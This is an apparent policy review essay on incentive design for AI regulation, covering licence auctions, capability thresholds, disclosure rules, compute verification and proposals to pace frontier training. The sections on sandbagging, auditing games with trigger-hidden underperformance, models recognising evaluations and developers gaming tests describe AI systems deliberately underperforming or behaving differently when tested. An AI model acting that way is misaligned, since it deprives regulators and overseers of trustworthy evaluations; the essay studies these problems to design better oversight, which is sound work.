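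A better design would use two bets and pay out the smaller of the two payouts. One bet would be that men's approval rate is less than 5 points above women's, and the other that women's is less than 5 points above men's. A lender that breaks the limit in either direction cannot profit on average from one of the bets, so it cannot profit on average from the smaller payout, while a fair lender eventually wins both bets.

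### Prizes for beating the threshold

All of these licences enforce a minimum, and developers have little reason to exceed it. In the model of Bornstein and colleagues, the regulator sets a threshold for a compliance score, and a developer has to spend p to reach it. If deployment is worth v and the developer spends b, its profit is v − b as long as b is at least p. Spending more than p only reduces profit, so the developer spends exactly p if v is larger than p, and otherwise stays out. If reaching the threshold costs $50 million, a developer with a model worth $80 million and one with a model worth $800 million will submit equally safe models.

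Bornstein and colleagues propose an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. The bid here is the money a developer spends on making its model compliant, which it can't recover. The auction has four steps:

1. The regulator announces the threshold and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster review.
2. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects any that score below the threshold.
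3. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random.
4. All of these models may go on the market, and the higher-scoring one in each pair also wins the prize.

Developers value the prize differently. Let F(z) be the share of competitors who value it at less than z, and f(z) the corresponding density. In equilibrium, those who value the prize more spend more, so a developer that values it at z wins with probability F(z). Spending a little more would let it overtake the competitors just above it, which is worth z × f(z) for each small step. It increases its spending until the next step costs that much. Adding up the steps gives the best bid for a developer that values the prize at w:

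b(w) = p + ∫₀ʷ z f(z) dz.

The integral is positive for any participant who values the prize, so each of them spends more than the threshold requires. If values are spread evenly between zero and $40 million, a participant who values the prize at w million dollars spends an extra w²/80 million dollars.

| Value of the prize to the developer | Chance of winning | Spending above the threshold | Average gain from the prize, after this spending |
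|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| $20 million | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $40 million | 100% | $20 million | $20 million |

The last column shows why prizes also attract more participants. A developer whose deployment is worth $47 million would not pay $50 million to reach a threshold with no prize, because it would lose $3 million. If it values the prize at $20 million, the average gain of $5 million turns that loss into a profit of $2 million.

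Cash prizes are expensive for the regulator. In this example, developers spend an average of $6.7 million above the threshold, but the prizes average $13.3 million per developer, so the regulator pays about two dollars for each extra dollar spent on compliance. Offering faster review instead may cost less, but it gives auditors less time with the highest-scoring models, which may include those whose developers gamed the test.

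Bornstein and colleagues simulated the auction numerically for two assumed distributions of value, with no real companies involved. Compared with a bare threshold, the auction raised participation by more than 15 percent and average spending on compliance by more than 20 percent. The gain in participation disappears when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to reach. The increase in spending also depends on the cost of reaching the threshold. If values are evenly distributed, their formula gives an average increase of about 19 percent when that cost is a quarter of the most that any developer could gain, but only about 10 percent when it is three quarters.

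A model's safety doesn't rise in proportion to spending. To check that better scores cost more, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict gender from photographs of faces and varied the share of training images of people from a racial minority. As the share rose from 5 to 50 percent, their measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Going from 10 to 15 percent lowered it by 3.34, but going from 45 to 50 percent lowered it by only 0.45. If other kinds of compliance work have similarly diminishing returns, prizes will produce the least improvement where the threshold is already strict.

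Random pairing can be unfair, because the second-best model wins nothing if it is paired with the best. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times, or giving each developer a share of the prize based on its rank. Neither change prevents collusion. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, they could agree to submit models just above the threshold and take turns winning. The auction analysis assumes that each company bids independently, so it does not cover this case.

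### From the test to the product

Both proposals treat a test result as information about the product that people will use. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator draw their test data from the same distribution. This ensures that the two agree on the score, but the data may not resemble real use.

The bird experiment shows how much the choice of test cases matters. Only 5 percent of the training images had a bird on the wrong background, but half of the test images did. If the regulator had tested on images like those in training, it would have needed roughly ten times as many to collect the same evidence, because the ordinary images contributed so little. The regulator could choose a better mixture because it already knew which images were hard, but nobody has a complete list of the hard cases for a general-purpose chatbot.

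The developer may also change the product after the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines the contracts and documentation of six providers of language models. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes, and all six providers reserve the right to change or discontinue the service. Four of the providers use general model names that they redirect to newer models over time. Four also offer pinned versions that they intend to keep fixed. Even then, OpenAI warns in its documentation that infrastructure changes, which it makes a few times a year, can alter the output of the same model.

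A licence should name a fixed version of the system and expire when the developer changes that version. A betting licence could also continue after release. The auditor would then buy answers as an ordinary customer and add them to the record.

Gaming is a more direct threat, because obedience limits a developer's payout only if its test results come from its forbidden distribution. A developer that recognises the test can use a better model to answer it and serve the forbidden one to customers. If this raises its chance of passing from 6 to 30 percent, its expected payout is $75 million for a $15 million fee. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the fee to $75 million, which honest developers would also have to pay.

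Prizes increase the reward for gaming the test as well as for safety work. The auction proposed by Bornstein and colleagues assumes that a higher score always costs more, but it doesn't require developers to spend that money on safety. If $5 million of gaming raises the score as much as $20 million of real work, a developer will game the test, and an honest competitor will lose to it. Bornstein and colleagues leave reliable evaluation to future work. They suggest letting the regulator query the model or giving it a copy of the weights, and enforcing honesty through audits and the threat of legal action. The auction can supplement such enforcement but cannot replace it.

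### Who can afford to apply

The fee works only if the regulator knows how much a developer could gain. In the licensing model, the regulator caps a licence's value at R. Without a cap, that value depends on the market. For an AI model that would earn $10 billion, the regulator would have to raise the fee from $15 million to $600 million or cut the false positive rate from 6 percent to 0.15 percent.

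Capping the price or the revenue avoids this, and auditors can check revenue against tax filings and customers' bills. But a successful launch also brings market share, data and a higher company valuation, which the cap doesn't cover. A developer could accept an unprofitable licence to get them.

Both models also assume that developers care only about average profit. A compliant start-up with a 90 percent chance of passing still has a 10 percent chance of losing its $15 million fee, which could bankrupt it. Companies with good products may stay out if they dislike risk. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies how risk attitudes affect the decision to apply. Dislike of risk also makes non-compliant developers less likely to apply, so obedience still holds, but feasibility becomes harder to satisfy. A company close to bankruptcy may instead take a bet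 that loses money on average, because its creditors will bear most of the loss.

The incentive also depends on the developer knowing whether it complies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) relaxes this condition by giving the applicant only a private belief about how well its product works. The regulator's standard then affects who applies as well as who passes, so the regulator has to balance approving bad products against losing good ones, whether it rejects them or their developers never apply. AI developers are better placed than drug companies to predict ordinary test scores, because they can run a similar test privately before they pay. They know much less about rare failures that a test of a few thousand cases would miss.

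Offering several licences can help when developers differ in what they know. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a regulator can design a menu of test standards so that each type of applicant chooses the one best for its type, which reveals its private information. A single standard for everyone can do considerably worse.

Singh and colleagues warn that licensing costs may strengthen large incumbents. However, the fee can vary between developers, because deterrence depends on the ratio of the fee to the cap. With a 6 percent false positive rate, a start-up that accepts a cap of $10 million needs to pay only $600,000, and it could apply for a higher cap once it has earned enough to risk a larger fee.

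## Duties triggered by a model's dangerous capabilities

Many safety rules give a developer a reason to want its model to score poorly, whereas a developer applying for a licence wants a high score. This is because the rules demand stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack. Companies call the level of ability that triggers this duty a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the idea to a policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some rules instead use the amount of computing power needed to train the model as the trigger.

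A model can't fake the ability to solve a problem, so a high score on a test of ability is close to hard evidence, meaning evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. A low score may come from a weak model or from a strong one that is underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer may have arranged the underperformance, or the model may behave that way by itself. Training on leaked questions can inflate a score, but a developer that wants to avoid a duty has no reason to do that.

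### Who can imitate whom

Most of mechanism design assumes that anyone can claim to be any type. Under that assumption, the revelation principle says that whatever a complicated set of rules can achieve, a simpler set can also achieve by asking people their type and giving them an incentive to answer truthfully. A regulator therefore doesn't have to consider every possible procedure. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) asked when the principle still holds if each type can make only certain claims.

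A regulator can sometimes achieve its goal only by letting some applicants misrepresent themselves. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) goes through an example with three types and two outcomes. A regulator wants to give a permit to applicants B and C but not to A, and all three want one. A can pass as A or B, B can pass as B or C, and C can pass only as C. The regulator can achieve its goal by giving the permit to anyone who passes as C, because B can do this and A can't, but B then has to misrepresent itself. A truthful scheme would also have to give the permit to applicants who pass as B, and A would then get one too.

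The revelation principle can fail when A can imitate B and B can imitate C, but A cannot imitate C. Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules out such gaps. Ability satisfies the condition, because a strong model that can pass for a middling one can also pass for a weak one. Evidence that people can hide but not fabricate also satisfies it, according to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020). *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails, finding the best rule can be NP-hard even with only two outcomes. Strausz's remedy is to separate the claim from the evidence. B truthfully says that it is B, and the regulator then asks for the proof that only B and C can produce.

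### When looking weak pays

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI. The agent is the model, and its type covers what it can do, what it can find out and what it prefers. The paper allows that "preferences" may be only shorthand for consistent patterns in the model's choices. One type can imitate another if it can pass every test the other can pass.

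A revelation principle holds in this setting. Any behaviour that a designer could bring about through some arrangement of tests, messages and rewards can also be achieved by asking the model for its type, recommending what to do, and setting rewards that make honesty and obedience the model's best choice. The rewards must encourage both because a model could pretend to be weak and then also ignore the recommendation. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the result to repeated interactions.

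In the paper's sandbagging example, the designer tests a model and then limits what it may do, such as how much it may spend. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the model can determine it. Without a limit, a misaligned model would overspend by a fixed amount. The harm from spending too much or too little grows with the square of the error, so the best limit equals the average right amount on the jobs where the limit binds, meaning those where the model would otherwise spend more. If the model overspends by $40, the best limit is $60. That limit binds whenever the right amount is above $20, and the average of amounts between $20 and $100 is $60. In general, the best limit is $100 minus the overspending, unless the model can't handle payments that large anyway.

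| | Largest payment it can handle | Overspends by | Best limit if the designer knew its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: weak model | $80 | $40 | $60 |
| Case 1: strong model | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| Case 2: weak model | $80 | $10 | $80 |
| Case 2: strong model | $100 | $40 | $60 |

In case 1 the more capable model is better aligned. Looking weak would cut its limit from $90 to $60, so it has no incentive to do so, and the weak model can't pass for strong. The designer therefore does as well as if it had known both types from the start.

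In case 2 the more capable model is worse aligned, and it can raise its limit from $60 to $80 by underperforming. A schedule that prevents this must give stronger models at least as high a limit as weaker ones. The best such schedule is a single limit for everyone, so testing adds nothing. If the two models are equally likely, that limit is about $71, which is too tight for the weak model and too loose for the strong one. Bergemann and colleagues also consider models that are worst aligned at middling levels of ability. In that case, the best schedule sets a common limit for the middling models and gives more freedom to those shown to be highly capable.

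These results assume that the designer knows how alignment changes with capability, which nobody currently knows. They also assume that the designer can't check afterwards what the right action was. If the designer could observe both the action and the circumstances exactly, it could reward the right choice directly.

Case 1 has a further weakness when a company can act on the model's behalf. A rule that gives stronger models more freedom rewards faking strength. A weak model can't do this alone, but its developer could train it on leaked test questions or have a better model take the test. Most actual policies have the problem in case 2. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Bergemann and colleagues quote all become stricter as measured capability rises, so a low score is an advantage.

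### Why a developer might not want to know

Tests can miss a dangerous capability because the model underperforms or because the developer tests weakly, and either can happen without the other. The simplest way for a developer to avoid a bad result is not to look for it. Fines can change the developer's behaviour but not the model's.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied this problem for ordinary products. If customers knew that every firm had tested, they would take silence as a sign of a bad result. The firm with the best result would publish it, then the next best, until only the worst stayed silent. But if silence may also mean that a firm never tested, firms can conceal bad results by staying silent. Requiring firms to disclose what they know prevents this but discourages them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell show that either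 mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find the same trade-off in enforcement, where stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also reduces testing.

A regulator could also require the tests, but it would have to know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

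Capability duties can further weaken a developer's incentive to test. A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model still gains something from testing, because a favorable result lets it charge more. But if a test can only trigger a costly duty, a developer that cares only about profit is better off not testing.

Suppose safeguards cost $30 million. A thorough test costs $4 million and finds the dangerous ability in 90 percent of the models that have it. A light test costs $1 million and finds it in 30 percent. Neither test flags a harmless model. The table shows the developer's average total cost under three rules.

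| Safeguards apply | Model | No test | Light test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if a test finds the ability | dangerous | $0 | $10 million | $31 million |
| if a test finds the ability | harmless | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |
| unless some test finds nothing | dangerous | $30 million | $10 million | $31 million |
| unless some test finds nothing | harmless | $30 million | $1 million | $4 million |
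| unless a thorough test finds nothing | dangerous | $30 million | $31 million | $31 million |
| unless a thorough test finds nothing | harmless | $30 million | $31 million | $4 million |

Under the first rule, both developers prefer no test, and if the regulator requires one, both choose the light test. Making the thorough test free wouldn't help, because the developer of the dangerous model would still expect to pay $27 million for safeguards.

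The second rule reverses the default, so that missing evidence counts against the developer. The developer of the harmless model no longer skips testing, but the light test is still the cheapest choice for both developers, and the dangerous model escapes safeguards 70 percent of the time. Reversing the default works only when combined with a standard for the test, as in the third rule. The developer of the dangerous model then accepts the safeguards, and the developer of the harmless model pays for a thorough test and is exempt. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a related conclusion about sellers who choose their own tests. They expect simple pass/fail certificates to dominate such markets, and find that a planner can improve matters by raising the standard.

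The third rule is fragile in this example. A thorough test misses one dangerous model in ten, so the chance of passing is worth $3 million to that developer, just below the price of the test. If the safeguards also delayed a launch worth $200 million, the same chance would be worth $23 million, and the developer would take the test. A developer that doesn't know what its model can do will also take it, unless it is more than 96 percent sure that the model has the dangerous ability. And if a developer could spend $2 million to conceal the ability and cut the detection rate from 90 percent to 30 percent, its average cost would be $15 million, half the price of the safeguards. Developers can therefore still gain from a false low score, even though the reversed default penalizes them for missing evidence.

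### What the reversed default costs

Under the third rule, even developers of weak models pay for thorough tests. If nine of ten models are harmless, their developers spend a total of $36 million on tests, and the developer of the tenth spends $30 million on safeguards. Compared with no testing, the rule is worthwhile only if the safeguards prevent more than $66 million of expected harm. If the test wrongly flagged one harmless model in ten, each of the nine developers would expect to pay $7 million instead of $4 million. A start-up whose product would earn $3 million could afford neither the test nor the safeguards.

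Compliance costs much more in total if no test can satisfy the regulator, because every developer then needs the full safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A regulator that took this literally would never grant an exemption. To grant any, it would have to state how much doubt it would accept, and perhaps exempt small, old or narrowly specialised models without a test.

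Google DeepMind has tried to make a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the company's two-part argument. DeepMind argues first that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a good understanding of its own situation to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Second, it argues that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The reviewers praised the argument as unusually explicit about its structure and some of the ways it could fail. But the second part rests on low scores on substitute tasks, and such scores are the weaker kind of evidence.

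### How much testing it takes

The detection rates in the example were invented. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to think about where such rates come from. They put danger on a single scale and treat test results as a lower bound, since a test can show that a model has reached some level but not that it could go no further. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, k, which is higher where there are more and better tests. If k is constant, the chance that testing has missed a model at distance d past the threshold is

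e^(−k × d).

In their illustration the threshold is at level 5 of 10, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other.

| Position of the model | Missed by strong tests (k = 2) | Missed by thin tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level past the threshold | 14% | 61% |
| 2 levels past | 2% | 37% |
| 5 levels past | under 0.01% | 8% |
| 5 levels past, with k only 0.1 after the first level | 9% | 41% |

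In the last row, evaluators prepared for the threshold and had no money left to test for more dangerous capabilities. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing it altogether exceeds 80 percent.

Measured danger is about 1/k levels below true danger, or half a level for strong tests and two levels for weak ones. A rule can allow for this by triggering duties before the measured score reaches the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly let a model keep its existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. To reward effort in testing, the margin should be wider for developers with weaker tests.

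Bova and colleagues expect competition to erode testing, because companies racing to release first have less time for evaluation. Tests for the most severe dangers are eroded most. In their simulation, early funding keeps estimates of danger accurate at first, but funding then falls and the estimates drop well behind just after models cross the threshold. To an outsider, this could look like slower growth in danger.

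The model leaves out false alarms, and its numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and found it hard to infer the sensitivity of any of them. An auditor could estimate an evaluation's sensitivity by running it on AI models known to have the ability and counting how many it detects.

### Hidden ability and missing ability

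*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It could study the models' answers and internal activity but could not train them.

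The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming models. It named the missed model as the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training was better at restoring ability than at exposing concealment. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and only learned afterwards that it worked. Some harmless models improved too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This is less of a problem for a capability threshold, because the regulator can apply the duty to the score after training without deciding why the earlier score was lower. If a harmless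 model crosses the threshold after one example, its users could also bring out that ability with little effort.

The exercise used only ten models, including a trial round, and one team of evaluators, so it can't give reliable detection rates. Its setup is closer to a developer acting dishonestly than to a model underperforming by itself. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden behind a trigger may be easier to recover than ones hidden in other ways. An auditor also needs permission to train the model, which black-box access doesn't include.

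A model with no planted trigger could underperform selectively only if it recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of 413 evaluations from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

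Capability tests measure what models can do when asked, and the evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two experiments that added or removed a model's written reasoning about being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Bergemann and colleagues cite cases in which models did worse on purpose after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

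*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

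A rule can make the developer responsible for getting the model to perform as well as it can on dangerous-capability tests, even though a fine can't deter the model from underperforming. Without such a rule, an honest developer and one that hopes for a low score would report the same result when a model underperforms.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also get a low score openly by testing a model that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, since the model may refuse tasks it is able to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators need results from tests without safeguards, which measure the model's abilities, as well as from tests with safeguards, which measure the protection they provide.

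| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses | Probably safe to serve to customers, and to publish the weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Complies | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses | May be safe to serve with restrictions, but the developer must protect the weights |
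| Dangerous ability found | Complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a developer reports only its model's test results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or has it but refuses to use it. Stolen weights would be dangerous only in the second case. Outsiders can also get past refusals with cleverly worded requests, or by training the model further where the developer offers that service. A capability duty should therefore depend on the results without safeguards. If it depended on the results with safeguards, a developer could remove its duty to protect the weights by training the model to refuse.

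When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only results from a "low-refusal" version of its models. Outside evaluators mostly tested the released versions. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, then under discussion, called for a comparison of results with and without safeguards.

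A developer could also manipulate the test by building the version without safeguards badly, so that it scores low on dangerous tasks. The developer may have to build this version specially for the test, because models are often taught to be useful and to refuse in the same round of training. Meta tested a version of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. Under the definition that Bowen and colleagues propose, the version should refuse nothing and should do at least as well on harmless tasks as the model on sale. An auditor can check both conditions, and if the version fails either, its low score on dangerous tasks shouldn't count.

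## Limits on computing power and the pace of training

Capability tests can miss what a model is able to do, so some policy designers would rather regulate what goes into it. They usually choose training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while a model learns. A law can cap that number or require developers to register every training run above a threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, a 2025 California law, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2026 the head of one leading developer proposed regulating time as well, by requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

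*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset in minutes, but a large training run needs a building, a delivery of chips and a lot of electricity. Much of the evidence about a training run therefore comes from companies other than the developer, such as the chipmaker that sent the invoice and the power company that reads the meter.

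Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 48 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell what its chips are calculating.

### What an inspector could check

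The simplest check is to count chips. Inspectors compare the chipmaker's sales records with the serial numbers in the racks to help establish an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have done. If the chipmaker sold 40,000 chips and inspectors find 38,000, the missing 2,000 would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Response times could also help inspectors verify a chip's location. If a chip returns a signed reply to a nearby server within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Counting needs no new technology, and governments can already use satellite images and intelligence to estimate what their rivals are building. But a count misses chips that a developer smuggled in or bought from a supplier that keeps its records private.

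Electricity use indicates how hard the chips are working. A 48-megawatt site that draws 10 megawatts can't be running them all at full speed. Power companies already meter this use, although a developer with its own generators could avoid their meters. The main limitation is that a busy site may be answering customers' questions rather than training a model.

Network traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that serve customers communicate much less with distant parts of the site. An inspector could help check a claim that a group of chips is only serving customers by attaching a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. This evidence is getting weaker, partly because of reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.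 Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers. Harack and colleagues also assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Re-running part of the training gives stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. An inspector picks some of the segments between copies at random, repeats them and compares the results with the saved copies. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 5 percent of them, repeating 60 has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, using 6 percent of the original computing. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer could try to keep its falsifications small enough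 to pass.

The last check is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key, installed by its manufacturer, to sign a statement of which program it is running. This could support a company's claim that the model doing its internal research passed certain tests. Chips already on sale offer a basic form of this. However, the inspector has to trust the manufacturer, which would be hard for China if the manufacturer is American, and has to believe that the chip's owner could not extract the key.

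*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team is a more credible source than the builders because it controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The article reports no results from either pilot, so nobody can yet quantify the pass-rate gap for these checks.

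Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides had inspected. The five-year estimate is more credible because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but it also depends on governments making the effort.

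### Proving that nothing else happened

A developer can prove it carried out a particular training run by producing the records. To prove it carried out no others, it has to account for everything its chips did, and the inspector has to know about all its chips.

Inspectors can check a declared site by comparing the computing time its chips could provide with the time used by the developer's verified work. Forty thousand chips provide 3.6 million chip-days in 90 days. If verified work accounts for 3.3 million, the remaining 300,000 are enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Repairs and idle time may explain the difference. But unless inspectors can measure chip use to within about 8 percent, they can't rule out a secret run of that size, though they can rule out one of 10²⁶ operations.

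For undeclared sites, the inspector can only search. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site 60 percent of the time. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4 percent, and a second independent search lowers it to just under 2 percent. More searches never bring the chance to zero, so an agreement has to state how much doubt its members will accept.

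Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and chips have many ordinary uses.

The usual comparison is with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible. But a training cap is harder to check than the treaty, which banned these missiles entirely, so that a single one was a violation. Data centres full of chips are legal, and whether one breaks a training cap depends on what its chips calculate. Anthropic says that such verification regimes took decades to build and that AI developers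 don't have that long. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

More complete bookkeeping also exposes more secrets. Network taps may copy customers' data, and re-running a training segment requires the model's weights. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, and consider it the central political obstacle to some agreements, because intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI too. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after years of work.

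The shared data centre is meant to ease the trade-off. Each side would inspect the centre's hardware and software in advance, and the centre could then check a rival's records without releasing them. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, but they are far too slow for models of this size.

### Joining and complying

A government can compel companies on its own territory to accept inspections, but an international agreement has to attract its members. Countries must gain more by joining than by staying out, and more by complying than by cheating in secret.

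Write V for the benefit of membership, C for the cost of complying, G for everything a member gains by cheating (including the cost it avoids), and F for the fine. A cheat pays the fine with probability p, and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability q. If staying out is worth zero, the conditions are

- joining: V − C − qF > 0
- complying: (p − q) × F > G.

The second condition is the penalty condition that applies to any audit. A larger fine makes this condition easier to meet but the first one harder, because honest members sometimes pay the fine too.

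In the table, membership is worth $400 million more than complying costs, and a cheat gains $1.5 billion.

| Chance of a fine if cheating | Chance of a fine if honest | Fine | Extra fines a cheat expects | Honest member's gain from joining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | $3 billion | $0.9 billion | $100 million | join and cheat |
| 40% | 10% | $6 billion | $1.8 billion | −$200 million | stay out |
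| 70% | 10% | $3 billion | $1.8 billion | $100 million | join and comply |
| 40% | 2% | $4 billion | $1.52 billion | $320 million | join and comply |

At the detection rates in the first two rows, no fine can deter cheating without driving out honest developers. Deterrence takes a fine of more than $5 billion, but honest developers leave once the fine reaches $4 billion. Either raising the detection rate to 70 percent or reducing false alarms solves the problem at no cost to honest members.

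Better detection is free to honest members only if the extra inspections don't expose their secrets. If the inspections leaked information worth $150 million to each member, an honest developer in the third row would lose $50 million by joining.

The benefit of membership also depends on who else joins, because much of it comes from knowing that rivals have slowed down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may be necessary but would lose too much by slowing down alone. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If one large developer refused to join and the benefit fell by $150 million, the third row would fail for that reason instead, and each further developer that left would make others more likely to leave.

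### A wait between generations

The 2026 proposals respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), a commentary that endorses the request, reports 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

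In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step may need new law, because some useful kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He suggests a "speed limit" instead, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

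Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The joining condition also predicts this difference for a company acting alone.

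An auditor could check the postponed training run fairly easily, because tens of thousands of chips would have to be idle or busy with other declared work. The wait is harder to check because it begins when training ends, and developers often keep training a model after it is usable and decide when to call it finished. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, the legal version would cover only a "significantly more capable" model, so a developer might divide one large improvement into several small ones. Parekh also reports that Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security research during its 14 days. Attestation could show which model the researchers were using, but not whether they were using it to make the next one safer or more capable, and the same work often does both. Someone inside the company would have to judge, which is why Amodei describes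 the embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

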